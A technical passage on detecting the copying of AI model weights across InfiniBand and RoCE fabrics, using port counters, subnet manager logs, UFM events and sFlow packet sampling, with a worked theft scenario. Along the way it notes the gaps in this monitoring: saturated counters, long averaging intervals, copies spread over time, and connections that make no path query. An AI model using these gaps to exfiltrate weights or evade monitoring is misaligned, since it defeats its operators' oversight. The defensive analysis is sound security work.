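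Some devices may also count packets and data by operation code. *perfquery(8)*, the manual for a Linux program that reads InfiniBand counters, lists these counts as optional. The ordinary totals combine data received through writes with data received in response to reads, and these counts could separate the two.

On Ethernet, a defender has to check where in the network card the counting happens. The Linux kernel's *Ethtool counters* (2023) describes several places where this occurs. The software counters cover packets that pass through the Ethernet driver, which RDMA data bypasses. The virtual port counters come in two sets, and the ordinary set excludes RDMA traffic. The physical port counters include all RDMA traffic, but virtual machines cannot read them. A monitoring agent that reads the software totals could therefore show a nearly idle card while RDMA moves 100 GB per second through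 it.

### How large a counter can get

A counter with too few bits fills up before anyone reads it. The table shows how long a counter of each width takes to fill on an 800 Gb/s port at full speed.

| Data counter | Largest total | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, in bytes (older Ethernet) | 4.3 GB | 0.04 seconds |
| 32-bit, in four-byte units (basic InfiniBand) | 17.2 GB | 0.17 seconds |
| 64-bit, in bytes (current Ethernet) | 18.4 billion GB | 5.8 years |
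| 64-bit, in four-byte units (extended InfiniBand) | 73.8 billion GB | 23 years |

An internet standard addressed this problem for Ethernet in the 1990s. A 32-bit byte counter could wrap in 34 seconds at 1 Gb/s, according to the standard's text as quoted in Safari Books Online's *SNMPv2c and 64-bit Counters*. The standard required 64-bit byte counters on interfaces faster than 20 Mb/s, and 64-bit packet counters as well from 650 Mb/s, according to Ferguson (1998), in *changing traffic counters to quad_t (long long)*. Every Ethernet port in a training cluster is far faster than both thresholds.

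InfiniBand kept its basic set of 32-bit counters and added an extended set of 64-bit counters. Lameter (2015), in *IB 64 bit counter support*, proposed that Linux switch to the extended set because the 32-bit data counters were filling up several times a minute. Jason Gunthorpe, another kernel developer, replied that he kept finding systems where several 64-bit counters always read zero, though in his experience the two main data counters worked. The Linux kernel documentation now describes the data and packet counters as 64-bit, but *perfquery(8)* still reads the basic set unless the user adds `-x`. On an 800 Gb/s port, a script that runs `perfquery` without that option would nearly always find the data counters full.

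Ethernet counters wrap when full: they return to zero and continue counting. If a counter has wrapped only once since the last reading, the collector can correct for it by adding 2³² (or 2⁶⁴) to the difference. InfiniBand counters stop when full. Harnedy states that they stay at their highest value until a reset, and O'Reilly's *Optional PM Attributes* describes the same behavior for the optional event counters. Lameter wrote of the 32-bit counters "wrapping", but the customers in Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* saw them stop at 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number.

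A counter that stops at its maximum is worse for a defender than one that wraps around to zero, because it doesn't count any traffic after that point. A 2 TB copy would fill an empty 32-bit counter before the copy was one percent complete. If the counter was already full, the collector would subtract two identical readings and calculate a rate of zero, the same as for an idle port.

The packet counter can help show that a data counter has reached its maximum and stopped. On an Oracle forum, User_QH55X (2020), in *IB Network measurement*, asked why the packet counts on a link kept growing while the data counts stood still, and whether the data counter was "Maxed". It probably was. With full-size packets, a 32-bit packet counter takes about a thousand times as long to fill as a 32-bit data counter. At 800 Gb/s, the packet counter fills in about three minutes.

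Error counters in the basic set are even smaller. The kernel code in Lameter's proposal gives 16 bits to discards and 8 to constraint errors. The constraint counter therefore stops at 255, so 300 forbidden packets from a server produce the same reading as 3 million. UFM's high-frequency list includes extended versions of both counters, which a defender should use where the hardware supports them.

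### From a register to a rate

Suppose a security team wants to know how much data server A has sent. As A's packets arrive at the switch, the switch port adds their lengths to its PortRcvData register. A collector then sends the switch a management packet that names the port and requests the extended counters. Management software on the switch, called the performance management agent, copies the current values into a reply. The collector records the time, subtracts the previous reading and divides by the time between them:

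average rate in bytes per second = 4 × (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two readings in four-byte units, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are their times in seconds. Ethernet counters are already in bytes, so the formula for them omits the factor of 4. UFM also divides the increase by the link's capacity and displays the result as a percentage, which NVIDIA calls "Normalized XmitData".

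An administrator can make a single query with perfquery, while UFM queries the whole fabric. Software on a server can also read the counters on that server's card from files that Linux provides. For an additional set of hardware counters, Linux reuses each reading for up to 10 milliseconds by default, and an administrator can raise that limit to 10 seconds.

The rate is an average over the whole interval, so a short burst looks much slower than it was. If an 800 Gb/s port is idle except for one two-second burst of 100 GB, the counter rises by 25 billion, ignoring headers.

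| Time between readings | Data in the interval | Average rate | Share of the port's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds, exactly matching the burst | 100 GB | 400 Gb/s | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 100 GB | 26.7 Gb/s | 3.3% |
| 300 seconds | 100 GB | 2.7 Gb/s | 0.33% |

Averaging hides how fast the burst was and when it happened, but not its size. The 300-second reading would look the same if the port had sent a steady third of a gigabyte per second. If a reading falls in the middle of the burst, the 100 GB is split between two neighboring intervals, but their sum is still correct. A defender looking for copied weights should therefore set alarms on the amount of data as well as on the rate.

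The longer intervals are realistic, since NVIDIA gives a default of 300 seconds for UFM's full list of telemetry fields, which includes the data counters along with temperatures, cable details and error rates. UFM collects a shorter list more often, and some equipment can report several times a second. ibdiagnet takes two readings one second apart by default, but only when someone runs it. The 22-second copy of a 2 TB model averages 53 Gb/s over a 300-second interval, less than 7 percent of an 800 Gb/s port's capacity. Someone stealing the model could spread the copy over a day and add only 23 MB per second. The totals would still include every byte, but the increase would be hard to notice on a port that carries much more training traffic.

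Readings from different ports are also taken at slightly different times. By default, ibdiagnet has up to 128 of these queries in progress at once, waits up to half a second for each reply, and retries twice if none comes. At 100 GB per second, two readings taken a tenth of a second apart differ by 10 GB, so the totals at the two ends of a copy will rarely match exactly, even when both counters are correct. The error does not build up, because the next interval includes whatever the last one missed.

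### What a total can prove

Barring faults and resets, the difference between two readings of a 64-bit counter is the total amount of data the port handled between them. But the counter doesn't record the data's source, destination, user or content.

A port's position helps identify whose traffic its byte total includes. A switch port with a single server attached counts only that server's traffic. UFM's full list of fields also includes the "link partner", the device at the other end of the cable. On a link between two switches, though, the link partner is the other switch, and the total combines traffic from many servers.

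Even at a server's own port, the total combines the traffic of all its programs, and of all its virtual machines if several share the card. It also doesn't show which server started a transfer. The data totals rise by almost the same amounts at the same ports whether server A writes 2 TB to server D or D reads 2 TB from A.

Network cards can count more selectively. NVIDIA's *Networking MLNX_OFED Software* explains that a card can assign a set of counters to particular queue pairs, and that queue pairs with the same set share one cumulative total. To isolate a suspicious connection, the operator would have to assign it a separate set before the transfer and check that the set counts data, not only requests or errors. An attacker who controls the server might be able to change the assignment.

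Port totals are better at ruling out a transfer. If a server received only 300 GB through all its ports during the period, it cannot have received a complete, uncompressed 2 TB model over the network. The defender has to include every port, since some cards split their traffic among several links. A thief could also compress the model or split it among several servers, so a small total at one server doesn't rule out theft.

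### Working out who sent data to whom

A defender has to combine the totals from several ports to identify a transfer. In a leaf-spine network, each server connects to a leaf switch, and a spine switch connects the leaf switches. For example, a network with four servers might have servers A and B on leaf 1 and servers C and D on leaf 2.

If server A sends 2 TB, server D receives 2 TB, and the other servers are idle, A's data must have gone to D. This is the best case for port counters, and it can occur when a cluster is between jobs.

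Byte totals for the links between switches can resolve some harder cases. Suppose A and C each send 2 TB while B and D each receive 2 TB. The server port totals alone cannot show whether A sent to B or D. But data from A to B stays on leaf 1, while data from A to D has to cross the spine. A's data therefore went to B if leaf 1 sent nothing to the spine, and to D if it sent 2 TB.

Training traffic makes the problem much harder. Suppose the four servers pass gradients around a ring, from A to B to C to D and back to A. Each server sends the next an average of 10 GB per second, or 3 TB in 300 seconds. During that time, someone also copies a 2 TB model from A to D. The table compares this with a different set of transfers that includes no data from A to D.

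| Transfer | Ring plus a copy from A to D | No data from A to D |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 TB | 3 TB |
| A to C | 0 | 2 TB |
| A to D | 2 TB | 0 |
| B to C | 3 TB | 1 TB |
| B to D | 0 | 2 TB |
| C to D | 3 TB | 3 TB |
| D to A | 3 TB | 3 TB |

Both sets produce the same total at every port. A sends 5 TB and receives 3 TB, D sends 3 TB and receives 5 TB, and B and C each send and receive 3 TB. Leaf 1 sends 5 TB to the spine and receives 3 TB from it. A second spine switch wouldn't help tell the sets apart if the leaves chose between the spines by destination, because leaf 1 sends 3 TB toward C and 2 TB toward D in both sets. A defender who knew that the job used a ring could subtract the expected traffic and find the extra 2 TB, but couldn't learn that from the counters alone.

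Network engineers call this the traffic matrix problem. The matrix has a row for each sender and a column for each receiver, and the port totals give only the row and column sums. With *n* servers there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible transfers to work out. The server ports provide 2*n* totals, but only 2*n* − 1 are independent because all the data sent must equal all the data received. For four servers there are 12 unknowns and 7 independent totals, and the links to the spine add one more. For 1,000 servers there are 999,000 unknowns and 1,999 independent totals from the server ports. The switch links add more totals, but far too few to work out every transfer.

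The totals can still set limits on how much one server sent another. A cannot have sent D more than D received. If A sent more than B and C together received, at least the difference must have gone to D. With readings every 300 seconds, A sent 5 TB and B and C together received 6 TB, so all of A's data could have gone to B and C. With readings every 30 seconds, the ring moves only 0.3 TB per link in each interval. If the whole 22-second copy falls within one interval, A sends 2.3 TB while B and C together receive 0.6 TB, so at least 1.7 TB must have gone from A to D.

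This calculation assumes that switches neither combine nor duplicate data. In-network reduction and multicast, which delivers one packet to many receivers, both violate this assumption. The extended InfiniBand counters count multicast packets separately, which can at least show that multicast is in use.

The limits also weaken quickly as the number of servers grows. If 1,000 servers each received 0.3 TB of training traffic in the same 30 seconds, for a total of 300 TB, almost any of them could have received part of A's 2.3 TB. A defender can reduce the possibilities by ruling out pairs of machines that the network does not allow to communicate. If A shares a partition only with B, C and D, and the switches enforce it, the calculation for four servers applies again, even in a cluster of thousands. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager stores the record of those partitions.

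## Subnet manager logs and fabric managers on InfiniBand

The subnet manager controls which machines on an InfiniBand fabric can communicate and what routes their packets take. Its logs can show that an unfamiliar machine appeared, what address it received and when it left. They contain no byte counts, because the subnet manager programs the switches and network cards but the packets sent between machines don't pass through it. Port counters give the size of a transfer, and the subnet manager's records can be used to narrow down which machines could have taken part.

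OpenSM is the easiest subnet manager to examine because its open-source code shows when it writes each log line. Logs posted by users of NVIDIA's own version have the same format, with some differences in wording. By default, OpenSM logs errors and basic information but not verbose or debug messages, according to *OpenSM Logging* (Rosenstock, 2014). Each line has a timestamp with microseconds but no year.

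### From discovery to working routes

The cycle starts with a heavy sweep, a full survey of the fabric. OpenSM identifies its own port, then queries the device at the other end of the cable. If that device is a switch, OpenSM queries whatever is connected to each of the switch's ports, and continues outward until it has found every device. New devices have no addresses yet, so each query carries a list of the switch ports it should leave by. Each device replies with its GUID, its type and a text description that it supplies itself, usually the server's name.

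OpenSM then removes any port it can no longer find. Rosenstock shows the resulting line in the default log, which contains "Removed port" followed by the port's GUID, LID and machine name.

Next, OpenSM writes the partition key tables. The default log doesn't list the members of each partition, so a defender needs dated copies of the partition configuration. The ibdiagnet program can also save every partition key it finds on the fabric to a file, according to NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Tools*.

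OpenSM assigns a LID to each port and stores the assignments in a file called guid2lid. An investigator needs this file to turn a LID from an old log into a GUID. The file lists only current assignments, so the security team has to archive copies of it too.

OpenSM then works out the routes and loads them into the switches as forwarding tables. The operator chooses the routing algorithm, and if it fails, OpenSM normally falls back on Min Hop. In a log from the forum thread *Understanding Mellanox OpenSM config*, the chosen algorithm found no root switches to start from and failed, and OpenSM then logged "minhop tables configured on all switches".

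The default log doesn't include the forwarding tables, but ibdiagnet can save them. With a saved copy, an investigator can trace the path from server A to server D and check whether the counters along it rose. This is less useful with adaptive routing, where switches choose among several ports according to load.

Finally, OpenSM activates the links and logs "Discovered new port" with each new port's GUID, LID and description, followed by "SUBNET UP". Zahavi (2006), in *osm*, proposed writing "SUBNET UP" after every completed heavy sweep so that administrators could confirm that the subnet manager had responded to a change. The message therefore doesn't mean that the network was down. In the forum log, the whole sweep took 0.12 seconds.

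Between heavy sweeps, OpenSM runs a light sweep every ten seconds by default. A light sweep checks each switch for changes in port state but doesn't contact every server. If a port is up but OpenSM couldn't identify the device at the other end, it logs an "Unknown remote side" error and tries again. A security team should follow up on this error because it means an unidentified device has a live connection to the fabric.

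Switches can also report changes immediately, and a report that a link has changed state normally triggers a heavy sweep. In a log that Wiegers (2009) posted in *opensm logoutput*, a switch reported a link change, and five seconds later the subnet manager reported that a port had disappeared. Link-change reports can be very frequent. In a log posted in *MLNX OpenSM force sweeping every minute*, a new one arrived 0.4 seconds after a sweep had finished. On a fabric like that, the report of a newly connected machine is easy to overlook.

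### Notices that matter for security

Devices report events by sending the subnet manager short messages called traps. The subnet manager also issues some notices itself. OpenSM records both as follows.

| Number | Event | Reported by | What the log identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | A port became reachable | Subnet manager | The port |
| 65 | A port disappeared | Subnet manager | The port |
| 128 | A link changed state | Switch | The switch, but not which of its ports |
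| 144 | A port's capabilities or description changed | The device with the port | The device and its new capabilities |
| 145 | A device's system GUID changed | The device | The new GUID |
| 256 | Wrong management key | The device that rejected the packet | The key and the attempted operation, but not the sender |
| 257 | Wrong partition key | The receiving device | Both LIDs, both queue pairs and the key |
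| 258 | Wrong queue key | The receiving device | Both LIDs, both queue pairs and the key |
| 259 | Wrong partition key at a switch port | Switch | The switch port, both LIDs, both queue pairs and the key |

Notices 257 and 259 are the most useful for investigating a suspected copy because they identify both ends of a rejected connection. OpenSM writes three lines for notice 257. When the trap arrives, it writes a general line and a "Bad P_Key" line, which identifies both ends but, according to OpenSM's code, includes only the last 12 bits of the sender's 24-bit queue pair number. A later "Security Notice" line includes the full number, but OpenSM stops writing that line after about ten identical traps in quick succession, while continuing to write the other two.

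The log can also miss events. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes the management-key trap as optional. A device that isn't set up to send traps has to keep events in its own queue, according to O'Reilly's *SMA Notice Support*. A defender who finds no violations in the subnet manager's log should therefore check that the devices were set up to report them.

Trap numbers can also be ambiguous. Trap 257 indicates a partition violation, but SHARP, NVIDIA's in-network reduction system, uses the same number for a wrong key in its management messages. An alert that searches several logs for "257" would match both.

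### What a key violation means

A partition-key violation means that a switch or receiver dropped a packet because it didn't accept the packet's key. Most violations have innocent causes, such as a job starting before the subnet manager has updated the tables, or a server trying to reach its old partners after the operator moves it to another partition. Repeated violations from one machine toward the servers that hold the weights are more suspicious, especially if nobody has recently changed the partitions.

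Management keys, or M_Keys, protect the settings of switches and network cards. The subnet manager gives each device a key, and the device drops requests that carry the wrong one. According to NVIDIA, the amount of protection depends on the level the operator chooses. At level 0, any machine can read a device's settings, including the key. At level 1, any machine can still read the settings, but the device returns zero in place of the key. At levels 2 and 3, every request needs the correct key.

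An intruder can therefore map a fabric at level 0 or 1 without causing a violation. At the higher levels, an administrator could cause one by running a diagnostic tool without the key. According to NVIDIA, iblinkinfo, which lists the fabric's links, has an option for supplying the key.

OpenSM logs a timeout and adds "Possible mis-set mkey?" when a device doesn't answer a query in time. Rosenstock expects this error to be temporary when it appears during discovery, and says it's usually caused by a change in the fabric.

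Queue keys (Q_Keys) apply to datagram traffic, in which one queue pair can receive packets from many senders. RDMA reads and writes over a reliable connection don't use them, so a queue-key violation is weak evidence of a bulk copy.

### A second subnet manager

Only one subnet manager controls the fabric at a time, though others may stand by in case it fails. The one with the highest priority becomes the master, and a tie goes to the one with the lower GUID. Someone with root access to a server could start OpenSM on it with the highest priority and try to take control of the partition tables. Management keys would still protect any device whose key the intruder didn't know.

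No trap is dedicated to this event. The first sign may be notice 144, because a port's capabilities change when a subnet manager starts on it. The log prints the new capabilities as a hexadecimal number, and the bit worth 2 is set if the port runs a subnet manager. The most direct evidence is the log lines that name a rival master or record that OpenSM is handing over control. OpenSM writes these lines only at the verbose level, so the default log omits them.

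NVIDIA documents several defenses. The operator can give all legitimate subnet managers a shared secret, the SM_Key, and list the GUIDs of those allowed to take control. Network card firmware can also block servers from sending subnet management packets.

### Path queries

Before two machines can communicate, each needs the other's LID. A program can get it by sending the subnet manager a path query, a request for a route between two ports. If, shortly before a large transfer, an unfamiliar server requested a route to the machine that holds the weights, the request would help identify the two ends of the transfer.

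The default log rarely contains this evidence because OpenSM records the details of successful queries only at the debug level, but logs many failed ones as errors. Rosenstock attributes several of these errors to queries that arrive while the fabric is changing, for example before the subnet manager has recorded the requesting port. An operator who wants to see the successful queries can turn on debug messages just for `osm_sa_path_record.c`, the part of OpenSM that handles them. This doesn't require a restart if OpenSM's per-module logging is enabled.

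Even a complete log of path queries would omit many connections. Programs that use the standard RDMA connection library, including much storage software, normally make a query for each new connection. IP over InfiniBand also makes queries but reuses the answers, and an optional service can store answers on each server. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for collective operations, usually makes no query. Its processes instead exchange LIDs and queue pair numbers over an ordinary TCP connection. Most connections in a training job therefore produce no path query, and a thief's program can avoid queries the same way. The TCP connection may appear in the Ethernet network's flow logs, which a security team is more likely to be watching.

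The subnet manager doesn't take part in connection setup either. When programs use InfiniBand's connection protocol, the two machines exchange the setup messages directly, as NVIDIA describes. A path query is therefore evidence that a program prepared to contact another machine, but the subnet manager has no record of whether it did.

An intruder who requests records for the whole fabric may be easier to notice. NVIDIA's subnet manager can limit the number of requests per second from each port, and NVIDIA's fabric manager has an event for unusually high request rates.

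### UFM and the open-source alternative

A fabric manager displays counter readings and the subnet manager's notices in one place. NVIDIA's UFM is the best-documented example. NVIDIA's *Threshold Crossing Events Reference* lists UFM's events with their default severities and thresholds. These are the events most relevant to a copy of the weights.

| UFM event | Source | Severity | Raises an alarm by default? |
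|---|---|---|---|
| Node is up | Subnet manager | Info | No |
| New cable | UFM | Info | No |
| Cable in a new location | UFM | Warning | No |
| GUIDs added to a partition | UFM | Info | No |
| Wrong partition key at a device | Subnet manager | Minor | No |
| Wrong partition key at a switch port | Subnet manager | Critical | No |
| Packets blocked at a port (constraint errors) | Counters | Minor | Yes, with a threshold of 1 |
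| Port above 95% of its bandwidth | Counters | Minor | Yes |
| Subnet manager not on the allowed list | Subnet manager | Warning | Yes |
| Two devices with the same GUID | Subnet manager | Critical | Yes |

These defaults suit a team that wants to keep the fabric running. In a large cluster, machines restart and technicians replace cables constantly, so an alarm for each event would soon become useless. A security team should raise the priority of events involving new cables, new machines and partition changes, at least on the switches near the stored weights. It could suppress alarms for scheduled work.

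The bandwidth alarm detects theft poorly. A short copy barely raises a 300-second average, and even while running, a copy at 92 GB/s would use only about 92 percent of an 800 Gb/s port. A large training exchange could easily set off the alarm.

An investigator should also check which events UFM saves. By default, a change of subnet manager raises an alarm but isn't recorded in UFM's event log. The alarm for a new link is logged but disappears from the web interface after ten seconds. UFM can forward events to a security team's own systems through syslog or SNMP, two common standards for collecting messages from equipment, so copies remain if someone clears the originals.

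UFM can also compare the fabric with a static topology file, in which the operator lists the device expected at the other end of each switch port. According to NVIDIA, if the subnet manager finds a device that isn't in the file, it should notify UFM and refuse to configure the device. This is the strongest protection here against an unknown machine, but somebody has to update the file after every legitimate change.

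NVIDIA makes broader claims for its anomaly detection. When it introduced UFM Cyber-AI in 2020, it advertised a system that would learn how a data center normally operates, then detect security threats and predict failures. An operator can test the specific conditions in the event list, but a general claim to detect threats needs to be supported by measured detection and false-alarm rates. Before relying on such a product, a defender should make test copies of a large file during training and check whether the product detects them.

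Operators who don't use UFM can get much of the same information from OpenSM and free command-line tools. NVIDIA documents the main ones.

- ibnetdiscover saves a map of every device and link, and iblinkinfo can compare the current fabric with a saved map.
- ibdiagnet saves lists of devices, partition keys and subnet managers, along with the forwarding tables and counters.
- saquery requests individual records from the subnet manager, including paths.
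- ibtracert traces the route between two addresses.

The operator has to schedule these tools, store the results and write the alarms. If someone connected a machine for an hour between two daily maps, the maps would miss it, but the subnet manager's log would still show it arriving and leaving.

### An unknown machine copies the weights

Suppose a thief plugs an unknown server into a free port on an InfiniBand switch. The operator uses UFM with its default settings and has no static topology file. Unlisted machines become limited members of the default partition, and the storage server that holds a 2 TB model is also a limited member. Limited members can't communicate with each other, so the thief's first attempt to reach the storage server fails. The thief then uses a stolen administrator account to add the new server to the storage server's own partition, copies the model and unplugs the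 new server.

| What happens | Subnet manager's default log | UFM events and counters |
|---|---|---|
| The thief connects the server | Notice 128 from the switch | New cable |
| The subnet manager finds and configures it | Start of a heavy sweep, routes configured, notice 64, "Discovered new port", "SUBNET UP" | Link is up, node is up |
| The first attempt fails | Notice 257 or 259, with both LIDs | Wrong partition key; constraint errors if a switch blocked the packets |
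| The thief adds the server to the partition | Usually another heavy sweep, with no mention of the partition | User connected, GUIDs added to a partition |
| The server copies the model | Nothing | Data counters rise by about 2.01 TB |
| The thief disconnects the server | Notice 128, notice 65, "Removed port" | Link is down, node is down |

The order can vary slightly because UFM and the subnet manager process some events separately. The log's timestamps show when the subnet manager recorded each event, which may be a little after it happened.

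The new server had no other work, so the amount of data the switch sent to its port shows how much it received. Only members of its partitions could have sent that data. If the storage server was the only other member that sent about 2 TB during the same period, it was almost certainly the source. The partition event gives the time of the change, and UFM's login records may help identify the account that made it.

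The records don't show who plugged in the server. An investigator would need door records or camera footage to find out. They don't show what the 2 TB contained or where the server is now. The GUID may be false, and the name in the log is whatever text the server supplied.

The outcome depends heavily on the configuration. With a static topology file, the subnet manager should have left the new server without an address. With no partition file, OpenSM makes every port a full member of the default partition, so the server could have copied the model without a violation or a partition change. If a thief used a server already in the right partition, the counters would rise by the same amount, but the copying would not add any entries to the subnet manager's log.

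### What RoCE has instead

RoCE fabrics have no subnet manager, so similar evidence is spread across the Ethernet switches and supporting servers. Switch logs show when a port comes up or goes down. LLDP, a protocol devices use to announce their names to their neighbors, can show what is at the other end of a cable, although a server may not use it. Address tables and the logs of the server that assigns IP addresses can link an IP address to a network card. If the switches exchange routes through a protocol such as BGP, its logs show when a route or a neighboring switch appeared or disappeared.

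RoCE packets still have a partition key, but no central manager assigns it, and network cards normally use the default. Operators instead separate groups of machines with virtual networks and access lists on the switches. The nearest equivalent to a partition violation is a packet that an access list blocks, which a switch may count or log if configured to. Records of configuration changes can show which account moved a port to another virtual network.

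Defenders can access packets more easily on an Ethernet fabric, which partly makes up for the missing central records. Hintze (2021), in *InfiniBand Network Monitoring*, notes that common traffic analyzers can't effectively monitor InfiniBand traffic between servers. On a 100 Gb/s test network that used RoCE and suitable network cards, Hintze could monitor the traffic with these tools.

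## Packet sampling and flow records on RoCE

Port counters could not show whether server A's extra 2 TB went to server C or server D, because a byte total has no addresses. Packet headers contain addresses, so a small random sample of them is enough to tell the two cases apart. In the ring example, A sends 5 TB in 300 seconds, or about 1.2 billion packets. If the switch exports one header in every 800,000, a defender receives about 1,500 headers. About 600 of them have D's address if the extra 2 TB went to D, and none do if it went to C.

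*sFlow Version 5* (Phaal and Lavine, 2004) defines sFlow, a packet-sampling standard that most Ethernet switch makers support. sFlow long predates AI clusters, but it works on RoCE because RoCE packets have ordinary Ethernet and IP headers.

### How sFlow works

When a packet enters a port, the switch decides whether to drop it and where to send it, then lowers a counter by one. When the counter reaches zero, the switch copies the packet and resets the counter to a random number that averages N, the sampling rate. Every packet therefore has the same 1-in-N chance of selection, whichever transfer it belongs to.

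The switch chip selects which packets to sample because nothing else in the switch is fast enough. McKee, Phaal and colleagues, in *Network wide visibility with Linux networking and sFlow*, note that the chip forwards billions of packets a second, while the switch's CPU can handle only a few million. In their example, the chip also cuts each copy to its first 128 bytes. Nokia equipment keeps 256 bytes by default.

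Software on the switch, called the sFlow agent, then adds several facts about the sample:

- the ports where the packet entered and left the switch
- the packet's full length before the cut
- the sampling rate
- the sample pool, a running total of all packets that the switch could have selected
- the number of samples that the agent knows it lost

The agent sends all this in a UDP datagram to a server called the collector, normally on port 6343. It may hold a sample for up to a second before sending it. The datagram gives the time since the switch started, in milliseconds, but not when the packet passed, so an investigator can date a sample only to within about a second.

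The agent also sends port counter readings, with 64-bit byte totals. Arista switches send them every two seconds by default, according to Arista's *sFlow*. A 22-second copy would then span about 11 readings, compared with one or two at UFM's default interval of 300 seconds.

The collector scales the samples up to estimate the traffic:

estimated bytes = (increase in sample pool ÷ samples received) × sum of the sampled packets' full lengths

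A full-size RoCEv2 packet adds 4,158 bytes to the port counter, so at a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, each sample represents about 3.3 GB. A 2 TB copy produces about 610 samples. If the network loses ten of them on the way to the collector, the formula corrects for the loss because the pool still includes every packet. The defender can also take the exact total from the port counter and use the samples to divide it among destinations. If 40 percent of A's samples are addressed to D, about 40 percent of A's bytes went to D, give or take a few percentage points.

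The collector should use the sampling rate in each record, not the one in the switch's configuration. Phaal and Lavine allow an overloaded agent to double N, and to double it again if that isn't enough. The agent must not return to the original rate by itself, so one busy hour can leave a switch sampling at a quarter of the intended rate for months. A loss count of zero doesn't always mean that no samples were lost, since an agent that cannot detect lost samples always reports zero.

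Adding up samples from the whole fabric would count some traffic several times. A packet from A to D enters leaf 1, a spine switch, and then leaf 2, and each may sample it. Counting only samples from server-facing ports avoids this. A sample's output port is less reliable than its input port, because most Arista models determine it by simulating the forwarding decision in software.

Ordinary samples leave out packets that the switch blocks. McKee and colleagues describe a separate sFlow mechanism that reports a dropped packet's header and the reason for the drop. Some switch chips support it, but an operator has to turn it on. If an access list blocks an attempt to reach the storage server, the report identifies both machines, much as a partition-key violation does on InfiniBand.

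### Default sampling rates

NVIDIA's *Monitoring System Statistics and Network Traffic with sFlow* lists the default sampling rates for Cumulus Linux, the company's Ethernet switch software. Faster ports sample a smaller share of packets, from 1 in 10,000 at 10 Gb/s to 1 in 400,000 at 400 Gb/s and 1 in 800,000 at 800 Gb/s. Arista's default is 1 in 1,048,576 at every speed.

A packet with 4,096 bytes of payload takes up 4,178 bytes on the link, counting headers and the gap between packets. An 800 Gb/s port at full speed therefore carries about 23.9 million of these packets a second.

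| Setting on an 800 Gb/s port | Sampling rate | Samples per second at full speed | Samples from a 2 TB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulus Linux default | 1-in-800,000 | 30 | 610 |
| Arista default | 1-in-1,048,576 | 23 | 470 |
| Most frequent rate Arista normally allows | 1-in-16,384 | 1,460 | 29,800 |

Because Cumulus scales N with port speed, a full port at any of these speeds produces about 30 samples a second. McKee and colleagues chose such defaults so that a flow using a tenth of a port's bandwidth would appear in the samples within about a second. On a RoCE fabric with large packets, such a flow produces three samples a second.

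NVIDIA limits a switch to 16,384 samples per second. A switch with 64 ports running at full speed would produce only about 1,900 at the default sampling rate. Cumulus accepts a different rate for each port, so a defender can sample the most important ports much more often. Sampling six ports at 1 in 10,000 packets and the other 58 at the default rate would produce about 16,100 samples per second, just under the limit. If those six ports connect the servers that store the weights, copying 2 TB from one of those servers would produce about 49,000 samples.

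Storing the samples is feasible. At roughly 200 bytes per sample, the default rate produces about 33 GB a day from a fully loaded switch, compared with 9.6 PB for the headers of every packet. For 100,000 accelerators with 400 Gb/s ports, samples from the server ports would take up about 52 TB a day at full load and 5 TB at 10 percent. But both Cumulus and Arista switches ship with sFlow turned off, so there will be no samples to examine unless somebody enabled it before the theft.

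### One sampled packet, field by field

Suppose A is writing the weights into D's memory, and leaf 1 samples a packet from the middle of a long write. The table shows an invented but typical sample, truncated to 128 bytes.

| Position | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the agent | Switch and ports | Leaf 1, in at port 3, out at port 61 | The packet came from the server on port 3 |
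| Added by the agent | Full length | 4,158 bytes | A full-size packet |
| Bytes 1–14 | Ethernet header | A's card to leaf 1 | The sender's hardware address |
| Bytes 15–34 | IPv4 header | 10.0.1.11 to 10.0.2.14 | From A to D |
| Bytes 35–42 | UDP header | Port 52113 to port 4791 | RDMA traffic |
| Byte 43 | Operation code | 7 | Middle packet of an RDMA write |
| Bytes 45–46 | Partition key | FFFF (hexadecimal) | The default partition |
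| Bytes 48–50 | Destination queue pair | 19,244 | The receiving endpoint on D |
| Bytes 52–54 | Packet sequence number | 10,567,432 | The packet's place in the sequence |
| Bytes 55–128 | Start of the payload | 74 bytes | The data itself |

Bytes 44, 47 and 51 hold flags and reserved bits.

Unlike byte totals, the operation code shows which side started the transfer. If A writes to D, the samples contain write packets. If D reads from A, the data still travels from A to D, but the samples contain read responses.

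Collectors have been able to decode these fields for years. In *Soft-RoCE* (August 2018), Gour asked how to view RoCE traffic in sFlow-RT, a collector program. Peter Phaal, a co-author of the sFlow standard, replied that sFlow-RT could identify the traffic by its UDP port but could not read the RDMA headers. The next day, Phaal released a version that could, with separate labels for reads and writes. A talk at the NANOG 96 conference in February 2026 introduced a wider audience of network operators to monitoring RoCEv2 with sFlow.

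The sample has no field for the sending queue pair, the user, the job or the file. While the connection is open, server D's operating system can supply some of this by listing queue pair 19,244 with the process that owns it and the queue pair at the other end. A defender who saves these lists every few seconds can look up the number later. Without such a list, the defender can use 19,244 only to group samples.

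A defender can sometimes identify the file by searching the model file for the 74 bytes of payload, which hold 37 weights at two bytes each. This search has the same limits as matching hashes.

### Why the length of a write rarely appears

A 128-byte sample is long enough to include the RETH, which contains the length of the write. Only the first packet of a write carries this header, so the sample includes it only if the switch happens to select that packet.

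If the thief's program copies 2 TB in one-gigabyte writes, only 2,000 of the 488 million packets are first packets. At a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, the switch would sample one of them in every 400 such copies on average. With 32-kilobyte writes, one packet in eight is a first packet, so about 76 of the 610 samples would include the header. But each header would show a length of only 32 kilobytes, which would not look unusual.

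### Counting packets with sequence numbers

Sequence numbers give a better measure of size. On a RoCEv2 queue pair, each new packet of a write has a number one higher than the packet before. After 16,777,215, the largest 24-bit number, the count returns to zero. Two samples from the same queue pair therefore show how many packets the sender sent between them, including all the packets that the switch did not select:

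packets sent = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) mod 2²⁴

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sequence numbers. If the next sample for queue pair 19,244 has sequence number 12,067,432, the sender has advanced by 1.5 million packets, or 6.1 GB at 4,096 bytes per packet.

Summing these differences over a whole copy misses only the packets before the first sample and after the last, which average about 800,000 at each end, or 6.6 GB in total. For a 2 TB copy, the shortfall is about 0.3 percent, whereas scaling up 610 samples typically gives an error of about 4 percent.

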